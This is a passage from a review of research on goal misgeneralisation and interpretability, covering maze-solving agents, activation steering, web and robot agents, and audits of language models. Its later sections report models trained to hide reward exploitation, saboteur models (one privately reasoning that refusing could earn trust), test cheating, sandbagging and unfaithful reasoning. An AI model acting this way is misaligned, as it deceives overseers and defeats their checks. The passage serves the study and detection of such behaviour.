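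In the corner mazes, every regret-based method tested worked when 1 per cent of levels had the cheese elsewhere. The best combination worked in all three games at every nonzero share of unusual levels tested, down to one in 100,000. But it relied on calculating the best possible return exactly, which is rarely possible in real tasks. When the same method had to estimate the best return from the agent's past results, it did worse than ordinary training at keys and chests. The approach also requires the reward to be correct in the unusual levels, and it can't select levels that the program never generates.

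If a policy is simple enough to read, researchers may be able to spot the problem before testing it. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree. The agent had learned to avoid lava and reach a goal in one fixed layout, and its rules showed, before any test on other layouts, that it had not learned the general task. When the researchers moved the lava or the goal, the agent got stuck. Retraining on random layouts fixed this. Getting stuck is a loss of competence, so this is not a clear case of goal misgeneralisation.

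### The yellow gem and the red line

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 runs, not counting runs in which the red line blocked its way. The agent seemed to have learned to look for a colour rather than a shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in this test. The game shrinks each picture before the agent sees it, which erased the line about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. In many runs, the agent may have appeared to prefer the gem when the line was missing from its picture. Ramanauskas and Şimşek built smaller mazes in which both objects were always visible and trained more than 1,000 agents.

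The first 100 agents were all trained on a yellow line and differed only in their random seed, a number that determines a network's starting weights and the mazes it trains on. Most strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. But when the line was green, many preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

The explanation lies in how the picture reaches the network, which is as three grids of numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. Pure yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line by using either grid. On a black background, the objects appear as follows:

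| Object | In the red grid | In the green grid |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (used in training) | visible | visible |
| Yellow gem | visible | visible |
| Red line | visible | missing |
| Green line | missing | visible |

An agent that relies on the green grid can't see a red line, so it goes to the gem. If the line is green, the agent can see both objects and may choose the line. For an agent that relies on the red grid, the colors are swapped. Both grids work equally well in training, so which one an agent learns to use can depend on the seed. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line, about as many agents preferred red as green.

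An agent's choice between the red and green lines also predicted its choice between the red line and the yellow gem, but it accounted for only 56 per cent of the variation, so this isn't the whole explanation. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it had probably learned something about shape as well. Agents trained on a red line, which appears in only one grid, still split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek can't explain why.

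Even if an agent reliably picks the yellow gem, "it wants yellow things" may therefore be the wrong description. The experiments also show that we can learn little about a training method from one trained agent. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one was highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Someone who trained five agents would almost certainly not see such a case.

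### Preferences and training history

Brown and Young (2026) later investigated whether an agent's choices outside training follow any pattern, using more kinds of objects and training histories. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, they trained 298 agents to find coloured shapes, such as a red cross, in mazes. Some agents trained on one object and others on two in sequence. The researchers then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which one it reached first.

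They tested whether a single list of scores could describe each agent's choices. In their model, the probability of choosing object A over object B is

P(A over B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

where σ is the same function that turns a probe's total into a probability. The score differences add up. If an agent picks A over B 73 per cent of the time, and B over C 73 per cent of the time, it should pick A over C 88 per cent of the time. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the favourite in 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs, leaving out near ties. Nothing in training required this consistency. It is what we would expect of an agent that wants some objects more than others, though an agent that simply heads for whatever stands out most to its network would be consistent too.

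In this study, shape usually mattered more than colour. The cross had the strongest influence, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. The yellow gem experiment suggested that colour mattered more, so neither result supports a general rule about which of the two has more influence on such networks. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history, so some of the differences between individual agents may come from the seed. Their averages over many agents are more reliable.

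Agents kept some preferences from early training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still tended to seek out diamonds and blue objects. If the two objects shared a feature, the second stage mainly strengthened the agent's preference for that feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

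Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts these preferences from the training history. It treats an object's value as the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training on an object raises its total value to a fixed level, and the values of more conspicuous features rise faster. This explains the weak preference for crosses. After training on a red diamond, a red cross already has some value because it is red, so training on it adds less value to its shape. In the model, training on one feature can also affect the value of another. If all values start at zero, the fitted model predicts that an agent trained on a red cross gives a blue cross about 63 per cent of the red cross's value, and a red ring about 25 per cent.

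The model identified the preferred object in 87.7 per cent of pairs, again excluding near ties, compared with 77.3 per cent for a version that used only the last stage of training. Its errors were barely larger for training histories it had not been fitted to. This is strong evidence that the preferences have a structure, but it doesn't show that the networks contain anything like the model's values.

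### When the mouse goes to the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of one such agent, which Langosco and colleagues had trained. The agent is a network that controls a mouse, which starts in the bottom left corner of a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of these networks, varying the size of the region in the top right corner where the cheese could be. When the region was a single square, the mouse ignored cheese anywhere else and went to the corner. Larger regions made the mouse more likely to find cheese elsewhere, although it still tended to go to the corner until the region was quite large.

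Mini and colleagues chose the network trained with the cheese placed in a five-by-five-square region. Going to the corner did not always lead the mouse to the cheese, so responding to the cheese itself could earn it more reward during training. In new mazes, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese, sometimes to the corner and occasionally to neither.

The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two squares. The routes to the cheese and the corner usually start out the same and split at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They collected 5,239 runs that had a decision square and in which the cheese lay outside the training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these runs, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often.

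A logistic regression, which is the same kind of calculation as a linear probe, was right 82.4 per cent of the time. It used three features of the maze instead of activations:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right-hand corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The mouse was less likely to go to the cheese when any of these distances was longer. Predictions based on the three features make over a third fewer errors than always guessing "cheese", but they are still wrong in more than one maze in six.

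The last feature is surprising, because only the number of steps should matter to a mouse trying to reach the cheese quickly. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it. Their evidence is fairly weak. Leaving out that feature lowered the accuracy only to 81.7 per cent. When they repeated the analysis on 13 networks from the series, including this one, the feature had no effect in three and the opposite effect in one. The other two features had the expected effect in all 13.

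### Eleven channels that track the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations, for a total of 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues looked at these grids for different mazes and found 11 channels that seemed to track the cheese. In channel 55, for example, activations were positive near the cheese and moved when the cheese moved.

To test whether the mouse used this information, they ran the network on a second maze and copied the values of the 11 channels from that run into a run on the first maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, copying them from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. Across 200 mazes, copying from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same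 place. The channels therefore help to guide the mouse, mostly by carrying the position of the cheese, but they also carry something else.

A broader measure gave a less impressive result. Mini and colleagues averaged the change in the mouse's action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes:

| Channels copied | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
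| 11 other channels chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

All the figures are small, probably because the agent has little to decide at most squares in a maze. But if the 11 channels carried only the position of the cheese, the 0.88 per cent figure would be zero. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the results are weaker than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely accurate.

### Redirecting the mouse

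In one experiment, Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5, a large positive value, as though there were cheese at that position. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze, in some cases ignoring real cheese. However, it sometimes ignored the edited location, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese, and it was harder to steer to squares far from the route to the top right-hand corner.

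They measured success by taking the probabilities of the moves on the direct route to the chosen square and calculating their geometric mean. If a route has t steps and the correct moves have probabilities p₁ to pₜ, the score is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

In mazes of 13 by 13 squares with the cheese removed, the score averaged 0.647 for editing channel 55 and 0.695 for editing all 11 channels. These scores are closer to the chance of making the right move at each step than to the chance of arriving. On a ten-step route, a score of 0.647 means a 1.3 per cent chance (0.647¹⁰) of making all ten moves without a detour, and a score of 0.695 means a 2.6 per cent chance. The score leaves out cases where the mouse makes a few wrong moves but still arrives.

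Putting real cheese on the chosen square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues take this as a sign that the network has other ways of tracking cheese. Real cheese changes the input image, which affects every part of the network that responds to cheese. The edit changes only the channels that the researchers found in one layer, so any other cheese-tracking channels still respond as if there were no cheese there. Similarly, making buzzsaws invisible in CoinRun did more harm than removing the buzzsaw feature that Hilton and colleagues had found.

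The edit may also fail to match the activations that real cheese produces. It gives all 11 channels the same value at one point, whereas real cheese may produce a different pattern in each. The grid of activations is also coarser than the largest mazes, so one activation can't always pick out a single square. Some of the difference between editing the channels and moving the cheese could therefore come from setting these 11 inaccurately, rather than from leaving others unedited. Researchers could test this by copying the 11 channels' activations from a run with the cheese on the chosen square, then comparing the result with moving the cheese there. Any remaining difference would have to come from parts of the network outside those channels.

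### The cheese vector

Mini and colleagues also edited the whole layer at once. They ran the network on a maze with the cheese and again without it, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. This difference is the cheese vector. They then changed the activations h as the mouse moved through the maze:

h′ = h + α × (h with cheese − h without cheese)

Subtracting the vector (α = −1) made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese at the decision squares of 100 mazes, but adding it (α = 1) had no effect. A vector from one maze also worked in another if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze.

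Subtracting the vector usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, though not in every maze, which suggests that it mostly removes the information that the cheese is there. The edit to channel 55 makes the mouse act as if the cheese were somewhere else. Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representing a goal, but a change in the mouse's belief about where the cheese is would explain both results at least as well. If an edit removed the goal and left the belief intact, the mouse would still register where the cheese is but not go to it. No edit so far has clearly produced this behavior.

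They made a second vector by subtracting the activations for the original maze from those for a version whose open squares extended further into the top right-hand corner. Adding this vector drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse any less likely to go there. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner, and that adding the vector raises this priority. However, the two mazes have different walls, so the vector may only represent an open path to the corner. The edits also do not show what happens between the layer that tracks the cheese and the choice of a move. Taufeeque and colleagues similarly say that this and other early work identifies what networks represent without explaining the algorithm the networks use.

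### Channels that mean "go up"

A blog post on the same network, *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, looks at the last convolutional layer, which is much closer to the choice of a move. Several channels there seem to represent directions. When the activations in channel 121 add up to more than 30, the mouse nearly always goes up. This is almost always the way to the cheese when the cheese is in the training region. If the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse still goes up about 95 per cent of the time but usually doesn't find it.

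Channel 73 does the same for going right. With the mouse at a decision square and the channel's total above 30, the post reports these results:

| Position of the cheese | Mouse goes right | Right leads to the cheese | Right leads to the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the training region | 98% | 98% | 2% |
| Outside the training region | 98% | 33% | 67% |

The mouse responds to the channel in the same way whether the cheese is inside or outside the training region, but when the cheese is outside, the channel usually points to the corner. The comparison is a little unfair because decision squares tend to be closer to the cheese when the cheese is inside the region.

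To test whether channel 121 makes the mouse go up, the author set it to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right-hand corner. The mouse then found the cheese in 52 per cent of mazes, up from 40 per cent, so the channel does affect its route. But the mouse rarely needs to go up to reach that corner, so any edit that made it go up less often might have helped. The post proposes that many parts of the network influence each move, some making moves towards the cheese more likely and others making moves towards the top right-hand corner more likely, and that the mouse follows the stronger combined influence. This is plausible, but nobody has yet traced where these influences come from.

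### Several goals or several tendencies

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals, and that the situation determines which one it pursues. The best evidence is how flexibly the mouse navigates. A tendency to go up and right would not explain how it reaches the cheese through thousands of mazes it has never seen, which require different moves, or how changing one activation can send it somewhere else by a suitable route.

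We can also describe the mouse without mentioning goals. It usually follows the route to the top right, and it usually turns off towards cheese if the cheese is close enough. Either description fits the finding that three distances predict its choice. The mouse might use distance to choose between two goals, or distance might just determine which of two learned responses is stronger. The case for the corner as a goal is weaker than the case for the cheese, because in some mazes the mouse settles short of the corner even though nothing is in its way.

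The two descriptions lead to different predictions about what the mouse will do when its route is blocked. The existing mazes can't test this well because they have no loops, so there is never a second route. A better test would use mazes with two routes to the cheese and close the shorter one after the mouse has started along it, leaving a detour that at first leads away from the cheese. If the mouse has the goal of reaching the cheese, it should turn round and take the detour about as often as it goes for the cheese in an ordinary maze with the same three distances. If the cheese only attracts the mouse from nearby, the mouse should hover near the new wall or drift towards the corner.

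The mouse could fail this test and still have the goal, since it has never trained on loops and may be unable to handle them. Researchers would therefore need to run the same test with the cheese inside the training region, where the mouse reliably goes to it. If the mouse took the detour there but not elsewhere, inability would be a poor explanation, and "tendency" would better describe what it does elsewhere. They could also run the test with no cheese, using the edit to channel 55 to set the destination. If the mouse took a detour to an empty square, that would show that the edit had changed the place it was trying to reach, not just the direction it was inclined to move.

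## How the methods fare on language model agents and robots

An agent built on a large language model is harder to study than the mouse, which learned everything it knew in mazes and could be tested in a new maze for almost any question researchers had. The language model has already learned to predict a large amount of text before reinforcement learning begins, so it has concepts of cheese, keys and money before it receives any reward. Its tasks may include shopping on a website or repairing a program. Nobody can work out the best policy for these tasks, so measures that compare the agent with the best it could do have to rely on estimates. Unlike the mouse, the agent can also give reasons for what it does, but these may not be its real reasons.

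### What reward changes in a pretrained model

One way to isolate the effect of reward is to compare a model's activations before and after reinforcement learning. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, did this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, as it trained on mathematics problems. They saved 13 versions, from the starting model to step 600, and read them with a sparse autoencoder of the kind used on the shape-sorting agent. Separate autoencoders would have numbered their features differently, so that feature 4,974 in one version had nothing to do with feature 4,974 in the next. They therefore trained a single autoencoder on activations from all the versions, froze it, and measured how far each feature moved:

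drift = average activation in the final version − average activation in the starting model

Only about ten of the 12,288 features changed substantially. The largest drift near the output was more than four times the largest drift in an early layer. Features that became more active responded to arithmetic signs, the marks around formulas and the breaks between steps, while those that became less active responded to the objects and units in the problem, or to connecting text.

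The reward helps explain this pattern, because the model received it only for a correct answer inside a particular wrapper, such as a pair of answer tags. Du and colleagues scored the answer and the wrapper separately. They also steered the starting model by adding the directions of the strengthened features to its activations.

| Version | Correct and wrapped | Correct in any form | Wrapper present |
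|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Starting model, steered | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Steering with these features reproduced the effect of training, while steering in random directions did not, which is good evidence that the features can produce the change in behaviour. Most of that change is in presentation, since the differences in the middle column are within the margins of error. The starting model could already solve many of the problems that training seemed to teach it to solve. Du and colleagues took 29 problems that a related model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the model from before training solved all 29 at least once.

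Another 2,000 training steps did improve the model's mathematics, raising correct answers in any form from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent. Removing a small set of arithmetic features from a trained model cut its accuracy on one set of problems from 35.8 to 24.2 per cent, but boosting the same features in the starting model recovered only 6 of the roughly 34 points that training had added. Du and colleagues suggest that these features stay active throughout the trained model's answer but fade in the starting model.

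The autoencoder failed to reproduce about half of the variation in the activations, so the results would not show changes in that half. The paper also proposes a test for entirely new features but gives no result for it. Even so, the change was mostly in the wrapper, and a researcher who saw the score more than triple and concluded that the model now wanted correct answers more would have misread it.

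### A web agent's invented buttons

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) examines an easily defined failure, in which an agent attempts an action that is not available. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a larger model from the same family, carried out tasks on live websites. At each step it was supposed to choose from a list of the actions available on the page. Over 300 episodes it took 2,071 actions, and 32.6 per cent of them were not on the list. For example, when its task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that was not on the list, although it could have clicked a link marked "Shop".

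A linear probe could often predict an invented action before the model had written a word. Given one invented action and one valid one, it scored the invented action higher 80 per cent of the time. Pushing the activations along a probe's direction, just as the model began to name a page element, removed up to 85 per cent of the invented actions and spoiled 7 per cent of the valid ones. At those rates, the share of invented actions would fall from about 33 to about 10 per cent. Steering worked considerably better here than on the language model in the grid world, where it had barely worked.

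However, the direction depended on the prompt's format. When Aghzal and colleagues changed the list of actions from JSON (a data format) to a numbered list, the probe became much less accurate and steering had much less effect. A direction that represented "this element isn't on the page" should have worked in both formats.

They had less success finding the parts of the network responsible for the invented actions. Their best edit strengthened one layer's attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and weakened three of the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. It fixed 8.9 per cent of the invented actions. Disturbing one component at a time produced invalid actions, but these were often nonsense, whereas the actions the model invented on its own were sensible phrases such as "Search make, model, or keyword".

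It was also hard to change one thing at a time, as researchers do when they move the cheese. Deleting the model's chosen action from the list made the model invent an action in only 38 per cent of cases, and after a single step the runs with and without the deletion were too different to compare. Corrupting the model's activations for the list often had no effect. In half of the valid steps, the model had used the same element earlier and could copy the name from its history.

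The model might invent a search box because it falsely believes the page has one. It might instead have decided to search regardless of what the page offers, which is closer to how Aghzal and colleagues describe it. The probe's success fits both explanations. To choose between them, a researcher would have to find the states that record what is on the page and check whether they include a search box when the model invents one.

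### A robot's states and decisions

Research on robots has partly separated beliefs from decisions. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) examines three policies that control robot arms from camera images and written instructions. Such policies usually learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, so the study tests the methods but provides little evidence about the effects of reward.

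Ahmed and colleagues fitted sparse autoencoders to the policies' activations and compared the features with state concepts, which describe the present ("the bowl is grasped"), and decision concepts, which describe the next action ("the gripper closes next"). They accepted a name for a feature only if the fact it described was true at least 90 per cent of the times the feature fired, including in attempts not used to choose the name. In OpenVLA, one of the three policies, they could name features for both kinds of concept under this rule, but could not name any single neurons or anything in an untrained copy of the policy.

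Ahmed and colleagues tested whether the policy acts through a named feature by clamping it, which means holding it at a high value, while the policy ran in simulation. For 12 of 14 movement concepts in OpenVLA, clamping the feature raised the share of steps on which the arm moved in the named direction from at most 25 per cent to at least 92 per cent. Clamping other features had little effect.

In another policy, π0.5, clamping a feature could send the arm the wrong way. One feature reliably accompanied decisions to move in a certain direction, but clamping it reduced such movements from 36 to 6 per cent of steps, while clamping random features gave 48 per cent. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the reversal to the way π0.5 encodes decisions and maintain that the feature's name is correct. The feature does predict what the arm will do, but someone who knew only its name would have expected clamping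 it to make those movements more frequent.

In simulation with π0.5, a monitor that used the features caught 99 per cent of failures and raised false alarms in 3 per cent of successful attempts. A monitor that used all the activations caught 95 per cent, with false alarms in 6 per cent. On a physical robot, neither monitor did reliably better than chance. The operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so there was little failing behaviour to detect.

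Explaining the failures was harder. When a gripper closes short of a bowl, an onlooker can't tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too early. The features might distinguish these cases, because the "close the gripper" feature can be active while the "near the bowl" feature is not. But when a language model wrote diagnoses from the record of active features, it named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases, about as many as a simple rule applied to the same record. The clamping experiments also covered only decisions, so they do not show that the policy uses its "near the bowl" feature to decide when to close the gripper. The part of a diagnosis that concerns the policy's beliefs is therefore supported only by correlation.

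### Searching for planted objectives

A robot's failed grasp is easy to recognise, but a language model could pursue an unwanted goal without any obvious failure. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) tested whether auditors could discover such a goal in a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward signal and conceal that it did so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. One of the paper's techniques was to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to hide its objective as the assistant may still reveal it when writing as someone else.

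Human teams can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) used AI agents instead. An agent working alone found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and often failed because it settled on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Success depended on interpretability tools and a search through the model's training data. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

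Interpretability tools were less useful in a broader test. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as favouring Russia's interests or flattering the user. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents describing it. All were then trained, in one of two ways, not to admit to it. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

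| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Varied prompts to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Varied openings for the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Activations steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

Whether tools that read or edit activations helped depended on how the model had been trained. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, five such tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. The rate hardly changed on models that had learned from conversations and had the same training against confessing. With the stronger training against confessing, the tools made the investigator slightly less successful. The idea of training on documents came from Marks and colleagues, which may partly explain why interpretability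 did better in their earlier game.

Some tools found relevant evidence that the investigator failed to use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competition problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. The autoencoder did help the investigator detect another model's hostility to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1. Some of the prompting tools raised this to 15.

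Prompting isn't always enough, though. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an audit by Taylor and colleagues in which access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose.

Planting a behaviour can also change a model in ways that affect the test. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) applied the logit lens to 19 models with planted quirks. The logit lens converts activations partway through a network into the words they favour. It revealed quirks more successfully in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A tool may therefore look weak because training has damaged the test model. Narrow training can also leave traces in the activations that reveal the behaviour, which may make a tool look too strong.

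Anthropic has tested its own audit in a similar way. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at the company, but did not train them to hide it. Bowman examined these and two harmless models with the help of an automated agent, without knowing which were which, and classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. Its conversations with the other two contained clear evidence, but averaging over thousands of conversations with milder faults obscured it. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores for worrying behaviour.

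### Behaviour that nobody planted

Auditors can check their answer against a planted objective. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviour that nobody had planted, so it had no known answer and relied on experiments instead. One AI model looked for surprising behaviour in other models' responses, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, a model called Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigating model renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses contained the mistake, so the original names had apparently caused it.

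They then asked a second AI model to predict which edits would change the behaviour. It did no better with any of three tools that read activations than with the conversation alone, although all three had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviour. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One tool stated the causal link in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where there was one. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and activation patching, because a predictor that could intervene could nearly run the experiment itself. Their result is therefore evidence against reading activations to find causes, but they did not test editing activations.

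Training can also lead a model to earn reward in a way its designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking. Du and colleagues use the term for one of their runs, in which the average answer to a training problem shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high, because the model had learned to give the bare answer. The model still needed the correct number to earn the reward, so it may have memorised the answers. It still wrote normal solutions to new problems, so "it wants to be brief" would be a poor description of its behaviour.

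A researcher who watched only the reward would have missed this, because a model that exploits its reward makes the reward go up. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, makes this point and recommends reading logs of what the agent did. In one case, the logs showed an agent that kept searching but did not base its answers on what it found. Using automated conversations, Anthropic has also found unplanned behaviour in Claude 4, including a tendency to settle into a "spiritual bliss" state.

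These are all tendencies rather than established goals, because none of the studies tested whether the model would find another way to reach the same result. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a more direct approach called IR³, which applies inverse reinforcement learning to a language model's outputs, but as in the corridor, many rewards can fit the same behaviour.

### The reasons a model gives

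The reasoning that a language model writes before it answers appears to be a simpler kind of evidence, but it can omit what influenced the answer. To test this, researchers add a hint to a question, such as "the answer is C". If the model switches its answer to C, the hint must have influenced it, and its reasoning should mention the hint. In a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, models trained to reason with reinforcement learning mentioned the hint less than 20 per cent of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026).

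The reasoning that a model does write out can also be misleading. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. Its written solution included the intermediate value 0.8, which led to 4. Attribution inside the network showed that the model had worked backwards from the hint to find a value that would give 4.

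Hints may be an unusually hard test, because a model that already has the answer doesn't need to reason. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. The grid world results are consistent with this, since the language model usually followed reasoning that researchers had copied from another grid. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) uses this idea to define reasoning as faithful if information from the prompt reaches the answer through the written text. This is a causal requirement, like the one for beliefs, and meeting it does not guarantee that a reader will interpret the text correctly.

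These experiments are about the reasons for single answers, but written reasoning has occasionally revealed something broader. In one case, an employee told one of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteur models to release another AI system, which the employee had no authority to order. The model refused, as a loyal model would have. But in its private reasoning, it wrote that its "actual hidden goal is to sabotage Anthropic" and that refusing might earn it trust if the request was a test. However, the model had been trained partly on documents describing it as a saboteur, so it might have been repeating what it had read about itself.

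Confessions can also be false. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered models towards honesty, the models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on false leads. A goal that a model states is therefore worth testing for, but a model that states no goal may still have one.

### Specialists' assessments

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) is a long review of mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks through their internal computations. It examines whether understanding how models work makes them safer. Training on human preferences and testing with hostile prompts both depend on behaviour, and the review describes them as unreliable against a model that behaves well to conceal other aims. The hopeful argument is that evidence from inside the network might expose such a model. The review also discusses ways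 to use this evidence to monitor, steer and edit models.

The review also says it isn't clear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural methods miss. It warns that a partial or mistaken understanding can create false confidence, and it lists when mechanistic understanding is necessary at all as an open problem in the field. It recommends that researchers judge methods by the strength of their evidence as well as by how much they seem to explain.

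Geva and Yao, who co-wrote the review, also worked on the study of the web agent, which reaches a similarly mixed verdict. The study concludes that the tools can detect an agent's decision before it acts and steer it away from a failure, but can't explain how it makes the decision. It argues that progress will require autoencoders trained on the activity of agents instead of ordinary text, methods for following a model's beliefs from one step to the next, and test cases with a known correct explanation, which do not yet exist for agents. The researchers had no independent evidence of which part of the prompt the model had relied on for a given action, so they could not have confirmed a correct explanation even if they had found one.
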